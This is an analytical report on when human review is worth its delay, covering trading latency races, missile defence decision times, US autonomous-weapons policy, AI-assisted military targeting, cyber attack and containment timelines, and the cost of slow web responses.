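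ESMA's *Call for Evidence on the market structure of European equity markets* (2026), from the EU's securities regulator, reports that continuous trading with public quotes declined between 2022 and 2025, while closing auctions, direct dealing with banks and trading firms, and the short auctions known as frequent batch auctions increased. According to the trading firm Virtu (2026), periodic auctions accounted for 13% of share trading in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in April 2026, and continuous trading for 52%.

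This growth may partly reflect EU rules that cap trading without public quotes, so it does not prove that investors are trying to avoid competing on speed. *ESMA Reviews Periodic Auctions* (Markets Media, 2018) reported that when the first suspensions under the cap took effect in 2018, market participants raised concerns that others were using the auctions to get round it.

A speed bump is a smaller change: the exchange delays incoming orders by a fixed amount. The American exchange IEX holds all of them for 350 microseconds. Since the delay is the same for everyone, it does not change who arrives first. It mainly protects orders whose prices IEX adjusts automatically to match the wider market, because IEX's own computers receive price changes without the delay. Another version slows only the orders that would trade against a posted quote, which gives the trader who posted it time to cancel.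 But that trader can then also withdraw the quote when an ordinary investor tries to accept it.

A delay at one exchange may only move the problem to another. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) describes a model by the economists Brolley and Cimon in which such a delay concentrates informed trading on the exchange that stays fast. Exchanges also have little reason to end the race, because they earn money by selling speed. Celent's *Déjà Queue* puts the price of one order-entry connection at Eurex at 72,000 euros a year, and notes that the technique in the Mosaic dispute requires three times the normal number of connections. A trading firm that slowed down alone would lose its races, and an exchange that did so would lose some of this income, even if investors as a whole would gain from a slower market.

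An exchange can reduce the waste and keep its income by selling priority openly. *Auctioning Time to Mitigate Latency Races* (Capponi and Zhu, 2025) studied Arbitrum, a blockchain network that began to auction a small head start to the highest bidder. Compared with similar networks, duplicate transactions from racing traders fell and the platform's revenue rose. The fastest trader still has an advantage under this rule, but traders spend less on racing and more on buying the head start from the platform.

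## Missile defence and military targeting

Missile defence is one of the strongest cases for letting machines act without waiting for a person. When someone fires a missile at a ship, a late decision may kill people rather than lose a little money, and the crew can't opt out the way a slow trading firm can stay out of the market.

### How long a defender has

A defensive engagement has five steps. A radar or heat sensor detects an object, and computers combine successive readings into a track that shows its speed and heading. The crew or the software then classifies the object as a missile, an aircraft or something harmless, and decides whether to engage it. Finally the weapon fires, and an interceptor needs time to reach the target. Any human check has to fit into the time not taken up by detection, tracking and flight.

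Take an anti-ship missile that skims the waves at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound. Because the Earth curves, a radar 20 metres above the sea can't see a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, or 92 seconds from impact. Suppose that tracking takes 10 seconds, and that the ship wants to destroy the missile 10 kilometres out with an interceptor that averages 600 metres per second. The time left for classifying and deciding is:

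decision time = (D − d)/v − d/u − s

Here D is the distance at which the radar detects the missile, d is the distance at which the interceptor meets it, v is the missile's speed, u is the interceptor's speed, and s is the tracking time. The missile reaches the 10-kilometre point after 59 seconds. Subtracting 17 seconds for the interceptor's flight and 10 for tracking leaves 32 seconds, in which a trained officer can look at the track, check for friendly aircraft and give an order.

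If the missile flies three times as fast, it reaches the same point in under 20 seconds, and to meet it there the interceptor would have to launch before the ship had a reliable track. Even if a computer decides instantly, the interceptor can't meet the missile more than about 7.4 kilometres from the ship. Each second spent deciding brings the meeting point some 360 metres closer, so a ten-second delay would put it less than 4 kilometres away, with little chance of a second shot.

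A close-in gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, is the last defence. If the gun can hit a target 2 kilometres away, it has just under seven seconds to stop the slower missile and just over two to stop the faster one. Drivers in the takeover studies often needed that long to start steering or braking, so nobody can usefully review the decision to fire.

Ballistic rockets give more warning the farther they fly. If we ignore air resistance and the Earth's curve, a rocket fired at 45 degrees to land a distance R away stays in the air for √(2R/g) seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The rocket and theatre missile times below come from this formula. All the times include detection, tracking and any interceptor's flight, so the time left for a decision is shorter.

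| Defence | Total time | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun on a ship | 2 to 7 seconds within the gun's reach | Switch the gun off, but not judge the target |
| Defence against rockets fired from 10 to 40 km away | 45 to 90 seconds of flight | Approve or veto a few interceptions |
| Theatre missile defence, against missiles fired from 300 to 1,000 km away | About 4 to 8 minutes of flight | Check a track and consult a superior |
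| Boost-phase interception of a long-range missile | Roughly 3 to 5 minutes of engine burn | Anything from nothing to a brief check |

Boost-phase interception means hitting a long-range missile while its engines are still burning, before it can release warheads and decoys. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds and the defender needs 50 seconds to detect the launch and work out the missile's course. An interceptor that averages 4 kilometres per second and starts 500 kilometres away needs 125 seconds to arrive, which leaves five seconds for the decision. If it starts 300 kilometres away, it needs only 75 seconds, which leaves 55. A defender can therefore give people more time to decide by placing interceptors closer.

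Plans for Golden Dome, the national missile defence that President Trump announced in 2025, include interceptors in orbit for this purpose. A cheaper network with fewer interceptors would leave less time for a person to decide, because the nearest one would probably be farther from any launch. The US government has said little in public about how Golden Dome will divide firing decisions between people and software.

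An attacker can also shorten the time per decision with a saturation attack, which means firing more weapons at once than the defence can handle. If 50 rockets arrive within a minute, an operator who needs ten seconds for each can deal with only six. More operators would help somewhat, but they would have to coordinate to avoid wasting two interceptors on one rocket. Software can reduce their work. Israel's Iron Dome, for instance, calculates where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground.

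### Who puts a system into automatic

Many air and missile defences offer several operating modes. In manual mode, an operator picks the target and fires. In semi-automatic mode (prior approval), the computer ranks the threats and recommends a response, then waits for an operator to approve it. In automatic mode (supervised operation), the computer engages anything that meets preset criteria, such as speed, height and heading, unless an operator stops it. In a very short engagement, however, only the preset criteria control the first shot.

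The local commander normally chooses whether the system waits for approval or fires automatically, within rules of engagement set by superiors, and can do so hours or days before an attack. A captain sailing under a busy air route will probably require approval, and may switch to automatic when intelligence points to an attack. People can therefore deliberate about whether to delegate even when they can't deliberate about each shot. But they have to judge in advance whether they are more likely to respond too slowly to a real attack or to fire on the wrong target. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after misidentifying them as missiles.

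### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. If an operator can end the engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, the directive calls the weapon operator-supervised.

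US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each shot. An article in War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. The article also objects to the phrase human "in the loop", because it suggests continuous oversight that even conventional weapons don't have.

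The directive requires most autonomous weapons to be approved by three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. It exempts operator-supervised systems that defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against "time-critical or saturation attacks". These systems may select only equipment, not people, as targets. A similar exemption covers operator-supervised defences for deployed drones and uncrewed vessels.

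The exemption removes only the senior review. Developers still have to test the weapon in realistic conditions and obtain a legal review. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request further input from the operator. The testing and legal review can take months without delaying a shot, because they happen before anyone fires at the ship.

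The exception has widened. The Department of Defense's 2012 version covered only local defence of manned installations and platforms. The 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles, as well as defences located away from the base they protect but connected to it by a network. Even so, an interceptor in orbit that guards a whole country would be hard to describe as local defence of a base. If Golden Dome's interceptors selected their own targets, they would seem to need the senior review, unless the deputy secretary waived it for urgent military need or a new directive changed the rule.

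A new directive is overdue. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline at early September, but no new version had been made public by early December. Congress may impose its own requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate draft is more detailed than the House's, which leaves more to the Pentagon, and it is uncertain whether the new rules will pass.

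Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Pentagon could therefore remove human approval from these weapons quickly by changing policy, without building anything new.

The Pentagon is also reorganising to field many more autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026) obtained a memo of 30 November 2026 under which a new command for drones and robotic systems is to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo doesn't settle how much autonomy these systems will have.

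Pressure for speed also affects testing. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt the most advanced AI models within 30 days of their release. Officials chose this deadline, whereas the time available to defend a ship depends on the incoming missile. Kane and Chaudhry support faster adoption but warn that the deadline leaves less time for evaluation, and that soldiers will avoid a model if nobody has worked out how it fails.

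### When the target can wait

An air force that plans to bomb a barracks seldom has to decide within seconds, because the building will still be there in an hour and the attacker usually chooses when to strike. A mobile missile launcher is an exception, since it may drive away within minutes. In a campaign against thousands of fixed targets, however, the pressure comes mainly from the number of targets and the labour needed to process them.

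The main American tool for targeting is the Maven Smart System, a platform from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence on a digital map and helps staff find and rank targets. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, an army corps used it to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional US command used Maven by March 2026, citing a memo that gave the system stable long-term funding.

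Cutting a staff by 99% saves a lot of labour, but it doesn't show that the larger staff was too slow to keep up with the enemy. The cut also removes people who might have noticed a mistake. If the 20 remaining staff worked 12-hour shifts and did nothing but check 1,000 targets a day, they would have about 14 minutes for each target, or less than three minutes at 5,000 targets a day.

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it arguably excludes software that only recommends targets to a person. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that runs the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the rules closer to where AI now most influences attacks.

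In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Bloomberg's account of internal documents, relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. The U.S. Air Force announced in its *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) that its own revised targeting doctrine incorporates changes to the joint doctrine and adds requirements for limiting harm to civilians. The military can combine more automation with more required checks only if it has enough people to carry out the checks.

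### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known figure on how quickly people approve AI-assisted targets comes from an April 2024 report by the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, based on the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

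The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Nobody disputes that Israeli forces used software to help produce targets, but the 20 seconds and the error rate come from the officers' accounts, and no published records show how typical they were.

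*AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations* (Mackiewicz, 2026) gives a higher range for Lavender's false positives, 10 to 20%. The range appears in a table of harm from automated or AI-assisted targeting, but that table also includes the 2015 bombing of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which American investigators attributed largely to human error. The range therefore adds little to the officers' own estimate.

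If the officers' account is right, there was time for longer checks. Half an hour on each of 37,000 names comes to 18,500 hours of work, which 50 analysts working eight hours a day could finish in under seven weeks. The officers also described another program that sent an alert when a listed man entered his home, which gave the attackers a limited time to strike. But the attackers could have checked whether he was a militant long before then, leaving only his location and the presence of civilians to check at the last moment.

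Twenty seconds is also too short to catch many errors. By Lijo's search formula, a reviewer who needs five minutes on average to find an error would find only about 6% of errors in twenty seconds. Checking someone's identity may take hours. The army had less incentive to review targets for longer because civilians bore the harm from its mistakes.

### Operation Epic Fury

Kane and Chaudhry, citing the Washington Post, report that the US regional command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in early 2026. They put the pace at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They also cite Pentagon data showing 13,000 strikes over 38 days.

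Many people can check targets at once, so a rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't limit each check to 86 seconds. Spending half an hour on each target would take 500 hours of work a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. The public figures don't show how many people checked the targets, how long each check took, or how many targets were already on lists from before the war.

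Officials have consistently said that people make the final targeting decisions. In a March 2026 statement quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, Admiral Brad Cooper wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could cut processes that once took hours or days to seconds. Schogol (2026), in *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, reported the same position from commanders in June. On generative AI, a defence official said only that the military might use it to rank targets, with people vetting the results, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026).

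Critics accept that a person approves each strike but doubt that approval is enough. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that approval may not ensure control when AI recommends targets and leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kane and Chaudhry add that a model's fluent recommendations and precise coordinates encourage people to defer to it. Both concerns are plausible, but neither shows how carefully people reviewed targets in this campaign.

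During the campaign, a strike hit a school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon was still investigating in March, and the public evidence doesn't establish that AI selected the school or caused the mistake. *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle*, a commentary in Global Security Review, considers AI an unlikely cause. It suggests that the targeting system relied on outdated intelligence that didn't show how close the school was to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and says that people validated the strike with satellite images and intelligence reviews.

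If that reading is right, human review took place and failed. More time with the same outdated file might not have helped, but a recent photograph or a call to someone who knew the area might have. Those checks take minutes or hours, and there is usually time for them when the target is fixed.

### Whether faster targeting wins wars

The argument for speed is strongest at the start of a war. An attacker who strikes quickly can catch aircraft on the ground and missile launchers before they scatter. Destroying launchers on the first day also leaves the enemy able to fire fewer missiles later, which makes a saturation attack less likely. If human review delays a strike long enough for launchers to escape, more people on the attacker's own side can die.

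The advantage may not last beyond the opening days. The 13,000 strikes of Epic Fury average 342 a day, about a third of the number of targets reported for the first day. Strikes and targets are different measures, and one target may take several strikes. Still, the comparison suggests that for most of the campaign, aircraft, munitions or the supply of worthwhile targets limited the pace more than the time needed to approve each target. Kane and Chaudhry also mention a claim that Maven has since reached 5,000 targets in a day, but that would help only a force able to strike close to that many.

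Mass may matter more than speed even for autonomous weapons. In the mission statement Vincent quotes, the new autonomous command emphasizes large numbers of cheap uncrewed weapons and "winning the cost exchange", or spending less on each attack than the enemy spends on stopping it. Kane and Chaudhry similarly argue that militaries compete on how widely they adopt a technology rather than on who fields the most advanced system first. A force with ten times as many drones can tolerate losing some targets while people check them.

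Fast strikes also can't make up for poor intelligence or poorly chosen war aims. American forces took Baghdad within three weeks in 2003 but stayed in Iraq for more than eight years. Quicker targeting would not have helped them work out how to govern the country afterwards, a question they had months to consider before the invasion.

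## Cyber attack and response

Network defenders get several chances to reduce the harm from an attack, each with its own deadline, whereas a ship's crew gets one short chance to stop a missile. Defenders can patch a flaw before anyone exploits it. Once an attacker is inside, they have to detect the intrusion, contain it by cutting off the affected computers, and recover whatever the attacker damaged. Attackers may exploit a new flaw within hours, spread between computers within minutes, and then stay hidden for months. Human approval mainly delays containment. It can also delay patching, but it hardly affects how long detection or recovery takes.

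### Fixing flaws before an attack

Software makers usually publish a patch when they announce a flaw. Researchers often add a proof of concept, code that demonstrates the flaw so that defenders can test their systems. Attackers can adapt the same code. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports in its *2026 Threat Hunting Report* that when flaws had public code, 88% of the exploitation it observed from January to June came within 48 hours of the code's release. By November the figure was 91%, and the fastest attack had come after 35 minutes.

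These percentages are easy to misread. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) presents the 91% as a share of all flaws with public code. *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* (Cerrudo, 2026) presents it as a share of the flaws CrowdStrike had seen exploited, which fits the wording of the company's earlier report. The second claim is much weaker, because real attacks concentrate on a small subset of flaws, as Tsarfaty and Begam found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (2026), a study for Microsoft. The trade news site SecurityBrief reported the 88% as a share of all vulnerabilities, with the time counted from disclosure. A security team that believed this would rush to patch everything within two days, when it would do better to identify the few urgent flaws.

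Other companies' samples give longer times. CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws. Attacks began within a day of publication for 36% of them, after two to seven days for 27%, and after eight to 30 days for 22%. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation started within a week of disclosure, as reported in Pogorelec (2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). CrowdStrike measures from the release of attack code, which may come later than disclosure, so its figures aren't directly comparable with these.

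The first attack may be minor. After a researcher released code for a Linux flaw in April 2026, about 94% of the events CrowdStrike saw in the first 24 hours looked like people testing it. But a group linked to Belarus was using the flaw within about 20 hours of disclosure.

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a report from Google's incident-response business, Mandiant, puts the mean time to exploit a flaw in 2025 at minus seven days, meaning that attacks began on average a week before a patch existed. In 2018 the mean was 63 days. A few very early attacks can make the mean negative even when most attacks come after the patch. If attackers use one flaw 100 days before its patch and nine others three days after theirs, the mean is about minus seven days, yet defenders had three days to patch nine of the ten.

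If no patch exists, there is nothing for a person to approve. When one exists, someone has to decide whether to install it, since a bad patch can break a working system. Two hours of testing do little harm if the attack comes two days later, but waiting a week for a committee to meet can be disastrous. An organization can have the committee meet sooner and still test the patch.

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that even a quick review will soon be too slow, because AI tools can now find a flaw and write the patch themselves. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the mean time from disclosure to the first observed exploit. That mean fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026, and the tracker projects one minute by 2028. If the projection is right, no one will be able to review a patch before the first attack. But the first attack hits one victim, and most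 organisations will have longer. The argument depends heavily on how much longer, which the tracker doesn't measure.

### Finding an intruder

Dwell time is the time an attacker spends inside a network before anyone notices. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for the intrusions it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained remote IT jobs under false identities. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that organisations took about nine days when they found the intruder themselves and 25 when they learned of it from outsiders.

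Human review causes no delay before an intrusion is detected, because nobody yet knows there is anything to approve. If a person then takes 15 minutes to authorise a response, that adds less than 0.1% to a 14-day intrusion. Dwell time, the period before detection, has risen mainly because more of the attackers in Mandiant's cases wanted to stay hidden. A short dwell time can also mean that the attack succeeded quickly. In 44% of ransomware cases, the victims first learned of the intrusion from the attackers, who had already completed the attack and were demanding payment.

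Companies' own AI agents may be making detection harder. CrowdStrike finds that activity by AI agents now produces 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as activity by people does. Most of these agents may be doing legitimate work, but reading thousands of files in a minute can look much like data theft.

### Stopping the spread

Minutes can matter once defenders have noticed an intruder. Breakout time is the period between an attacker's first access and the move to a second computer. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from about 48 the year before, and the fastest at 27 seconds. In another intrusion, attackers started copying data out within four minutes, according to SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026).

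The time available for a person to review an alarm is the breakout time minus the time the software needs to raise the alarm and isolate the computer. If the alarm takes five minutes and isolation takes one, a person has 23 minutes in the average intrusion. An analyst already on duty can check one routine case in that time, but an analyst who is asleep can't. No analyst can check a case in 27 seconds.

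Neither the average nor the record breakout time shows how many intrusions leave enough time for a check. The average covers only criminals, and it excludes intrusions that defenders stopped at the first computer, because an attacker who never reaches a second one has no breakout time. A late response still helps, because an attacker is easier to remove from two computers than from 200.

Mandiant's best-known speed figure is even less informative about human review. It measures how quickly criminals who specialise in breaking in pass their access to another group. The median time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. But hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's investigations, and they are so quick because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. In one case that Help Net Security describes, the second group's first live activity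 came about 70 minutes after the infection. That was probably enough time for a person to act on an alert about the infection, if they took a seemingly minor alert seriously.

### When automatic containment pays

Security software can isolate a laptop from the network within seconds. If the alarm was false, one employee loses an hour or two of work and a technician reconnects the machine. Shutting down a hospital's network is more disruptive, because staff lose access to records and test results, and restarting hundreds of connected systems is slow. Ireland's public health service switched off its IT systems across the country when criminals attacked it with ransomware in May 2021. Hospitals cancelled appointments and went back to paper, and full recovery took about four months. The attackers had been inside for eight weeks, so a few minutes' thought before the shutdown would have given them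 little extra time.

Suppose that security software examines 1,000 suspicious events a month, of which ten are real attacks. It flags all ten, but it also has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it wrongly flags about ten of the 990 harmless events. Half of its alarms are then false, even though it is right about 99% of harmless events. Compared with waiting for a person who would recognise every false alarm, acting automatically gains on average:

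gain per alarm = p·T·D − (1 − p)·W

Here p is the share of alarms that are real, T is the number of hours the person would take, D is the cost of each hour's delay in a real attack, and W is the cost of a wrongful shutdown. Suppose the person takes half an hour and, for the laptop, an hour's delay costs £20,000, because the attack may spread, while a wrongful shutdown costs £200. For the hospital, an hour's delay would cost £500,000 and a wrongful shutdown £2 million.

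| | One laptop | Hospital network |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of half an hour's delay in a real attack | 10,000 pounds | 250,000 pounds |
| Cost of a wrongful shutdown | 200 pounds | 2,000,000 pounds |
| Result of acting automatically, per alarm | gains 4,900 pounds | loses 875,000 pounds |
| Automatic action pays if there are fewer than | 50 false alarms per real one | 1 false alarm per 8 real ones |

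The software could wrongly flag about half of all harmless events on laptops and still be worth letting act on its own. For the hospital, with the same proportion of real attacks, its false-positive rate would have to be below about 0.13%. Better detection might bring the rate that low, but false alarms also become more common when a hospital's own AI agents behave in ways the software hasn't seen before.

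The hospital result also depends on how soon someone responds to the alarm. If half the alarms are false, waiting for a person is better as long as they respond within four hours. If nobody would respond for eight hours, automatic shutdown is better by an average of 1 million pounds per alarm. The hospital could avoid this choice by paying someone to be on call at night. But if that person approves every shutdown without checking, the hospital still shuts down for false alarms and also responds later to real attacks.

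The harm from delay doesn't grow evenly with time. A half-hour delay may do almost no harm if the attacker needs an hour to spread, but a great deal if the attacker needs 29 minutes. It therefore makes sense to isolate single machines automatically even where a person must approve anything larger, because containing the first laptop gives that person more time to decide about the network. The Cipher Brief's article, though critical of human review, also calls for rules that distinguish reversible actions from irreversible ones.

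The calculation treats false alarms as separate events, but one bad rule can affect every computer at once. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals. If an automatic defence could isolate any number of laptops, a similar mistake could cut off thousands at once and cause serious disruption. An attacker might also trigger the alarms on purpose. A limit on how many machines the software may isolate before a person reviews its decisions would prevent most of this damage and hardly slow the response to an ordinary intrusion.

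### AI attackers and AI defenders

AI has made some attacks faster. In an interview reported by Nicole (2026) in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*, Adam Meyers, who runs intelligence at CrowdStrike, described an agent that issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes, about one every three seconds. He also said the company had tracked about 26 adversaries using agents in the previous 30 days, more than in the whole year before that. Some of these attacks succeed. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers stole data from South Korean financial institutions.

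The frequency of such attacks is harder to establish. CrowdStrike's chief executive says that almost half of the attacks the company tracks are AI-assisted (Thoelcke, 2026, *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*). Using AI to help write a phishing email would presumably count, though it doesn't shorten anyone's decision window by much. CrowdStrike also sells protection against these attacks. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) adds that the company's threat-hunting report used to count only intrusions with a person at the keyboard and now includes automated ones, so its totals can't be compared with earlier years.

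There is less evidence on how well automated defence works. In May 2026, an attacker who had taken over a customer's account with a cloud provider sent nearly 200,000 requests to the provider's AI models in two minutes, until an automatic cap on the rate of requests, known as throttling, slowed them. The cap meant that nobody had to react to each request, which no person could have done at that speed.

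Joe Slowik of the alerting company Dataminr told a conference in June that processes driven by a human in the loop can't keep up with attackers, though he expected people to keep making the decisions (Palmer, 2026, *Cybersecurity Teams Which Don’t Leverage AI are “Doomed to Fail”*). His example was a flaw in widely used web software that attackers exploited within hours. A team of people might need days to compile a report on how to respond, while AI could gather the same information much faster. Most of the time saved in this case comes from the investigation, before anyone has a decision to approve.

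US Army Cyber Command, which defends the army's networks and attacks those of its enemies, is trying to keep people involved as it automates. In October 2026 its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop" (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch AI agents carry out routine tasks, and a governance board decides for each task whether an agent may work unsupervised. Each team of agents checks in with a human team every day.

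Eubank said that an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. Even if a daily check added a whole day, the work would still be about 60 times faster. This suggests that, at least for analysis, the army can keep human review and still get most of the gain in speed. The example is less informative about stopping an intruder within minutes. Watching an agent and meeting its team once a day is closer to supervised operation than to prior approval of each action. Ceder's account gives no error rates, which the board would need to release tasks safely.

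The army seems to intend to release more AI agents. A task force has mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). In August Eubank had told DefenseScoop that staff set the agents' guardrails daily and that people were still responsible for all risk. *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (Axios, 2026) reported that in April US Cyber Command, the joint command that includes the army's, was testing several levels of oversight but had ruled out fully autonomous deployment.

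After an army exercise with executives from 14 technology companies, Breaking Defense reported that Eubank had also called it "just unrealistic" to tell people to patch faster when AI can find and attack flaws. The simulated enemy used AI to adapt its attacks, arguably too fast for human defenders to keep up. The organisers chose this premise, so the exercise shows what the army fears rather than how real attacks go.

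### The work done months earlier

Mandiant judged that the vast majority of successful intrusions in 2025 came from basic human and systemic failures, and that AI was not the direct cause of the year's breaches. Exploited flaws were the most common way in, at 32%, followed by phone calls that trick staff, at 11%. Some callers posed as employees who needed a password reset. A help desk that always checks who is calling can stop such an attack however fast the attacker's software is. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82% of its detections in 2025, and attackers increasingly log in with real accounts, so it is important to limit what each account can do.

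Patching is often slow for reasons that have little to do with human approval. CrowdSec's *The 2025 Crowd-Powered Vulnerability & Exploitation Report* notes that attackers still exploit a Log4j flaw that became public in 2021, because organisations have patched it unevenly. Removing human approval wouldn't help a company that doesn't know which of its machines run Log4j.

Recovery depends even more on preparation. Ransomware groups now try to destroy backups and the systems that control user accounts, which leaves victims to "pay or rebuild", as Kutscher puts it. A company can instead restore its data and account systems from a copy kept out of the attackers' reach, but it has to set up that copy well before the attack. Rebuilding also requires knowing what the intruder touched. Intrusions with one stealthy program, BRICKSTORM, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations delete their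 logs after 90 days.

Some of the most useful work against attackers is even slower. Meyers said that CrowdStrike and law enforcement took about a decade to disrupt Sality, a network of hijacked computers that had run for 23 years.

Mandiant's evidence probably understates the value of speed, because companies call in investigators after an attack has made some progress. If software isolates a laptop in the first minute and the attacker gives up, there is usually nothing for Mandiant to investigate. Mandiant's judgement on AI also covers only 2025, before the sharp rise in attacks by agents that Meyers describes. But faster attackers make some preparation more valuable. If an attack begins before a patch exists, patching can't prevent it, but a company can prepare by keeping its most important systems off the part of the network that an attacker would reach first.

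## What slow decisions and slow replies cost ordinary firms

Delay can lose a firm business even when no attacker is trying to outrun it. A customer kept waiting by a shop, bank or supplier may go elsewhere or order less next time. Economists and web companies have measured these losses for delays ranging from a tenth of a second to a year. They mostly measured the customer's whole wait, whatever the reason for it. Human review is usually only part of that wait, so these figures put an upper limit on what its delay costs.

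### Fractions of a second

The cleanest measurements come from search engines, which can slow the page for a random subset of users. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, reported experiments in which Google added 50 to 400 milliseconds to its servers' response time. A 50-millisecond delay had no measurable effect, but 100 milliseconds reduced daily searches per user by 0.2%, and 400 milliseconds by about 0.6%.

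The drop in searches grew the longer the delay lasted. With a 400-millisecond delay, users searched 0.44% less in the first three weeks and 0.74% less in the next three. In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, they still searched 0.21% less than users who had not been delayed. A short experiment therefore probably understates the loss from a permanent delay.

Google measured the effect of delay on searches, and Microsoft measured its effect on revenue at its search engine, Bing. *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a two-week test that slowed the page by 100 milliseconds for a tenth of users and by 250 for another tenth. Each 100 milliseconds of delay reduced revenue by about 0.6%. In an earlier Bing test, a two-second delay reduced revenue per user by 4.3%, according to Web Performance (2010). That is only about 0.2% per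 100 milliseconds. Users may have become less patient between the two tests, or the first fraction of a second may do the most harm. The 0.6% rate can't hold for long delays, because a ten-minute wait would then cost Bing 36 times its revenue.

The evidence for some larger claims is weak. Marissa Mayer, then at Google, described an experiment in which traffic and revenue fell by 20% when the page showed 30 results instead of ten. She blamed the extra half second the page took to load. Kohavi and colleagues doubt this, because at Bing's rate half a second should cause a drop of about 3%. The experiment changed both the length of the list and the speed, so it couldn't separate their effects. Web Performance Calendar criticises similar case studies in which a company redesigned its site while making it faster.

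All the delay in the Google and Bing tests was machine time, and no person could check a search page in a quarter of a second. Even on this timescale, though, a delay does little harm if nobody is waiting for the thing delayed. Bing held back a panel on the right of the page for 250 milliseconds in a test with almost 20 million users and detected no loss, presumably because the users were busy with the main results.

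People at Microsoft do examine changes to the page before releasing them to everyone, which takes much longer. Each experiment that Kohavi and colleagues describe ran for at least a week. One tested a new background colour for advertisements, which cut revenue by 12%, or more than $150 million a year. If Bing had released the colour untested, it would have lost nearly $3 million a week until somebody noticed.

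Testing also delays good ideas. Bing's two best small changes each earned about $100 million a year, so delaying either by a week cost roughly $2 million. But only about one experiment in 500 does that well, and 80 to 90% of Bing's ideas fail. A week of review can therefore pay for itself, even at a company that loses 0.6% of its revenue when its replies slow by a tenth of a second, because users don't wait for the review.

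### Sales enquiries

The best-known evidence on hours-long delays comes from sales. Oldroyd, McElheran and Elkington (2011) argued in *The Short Life of Online Sales Leads* that most companies answer online enquiries far too slowly. They sent test enquiries to 2,241 American companies. According to Vivocha, which sells customer-contact software, they found that 37% replied within an hour and 23% never replied. Those that replied within 30 days took 42 hours on average.

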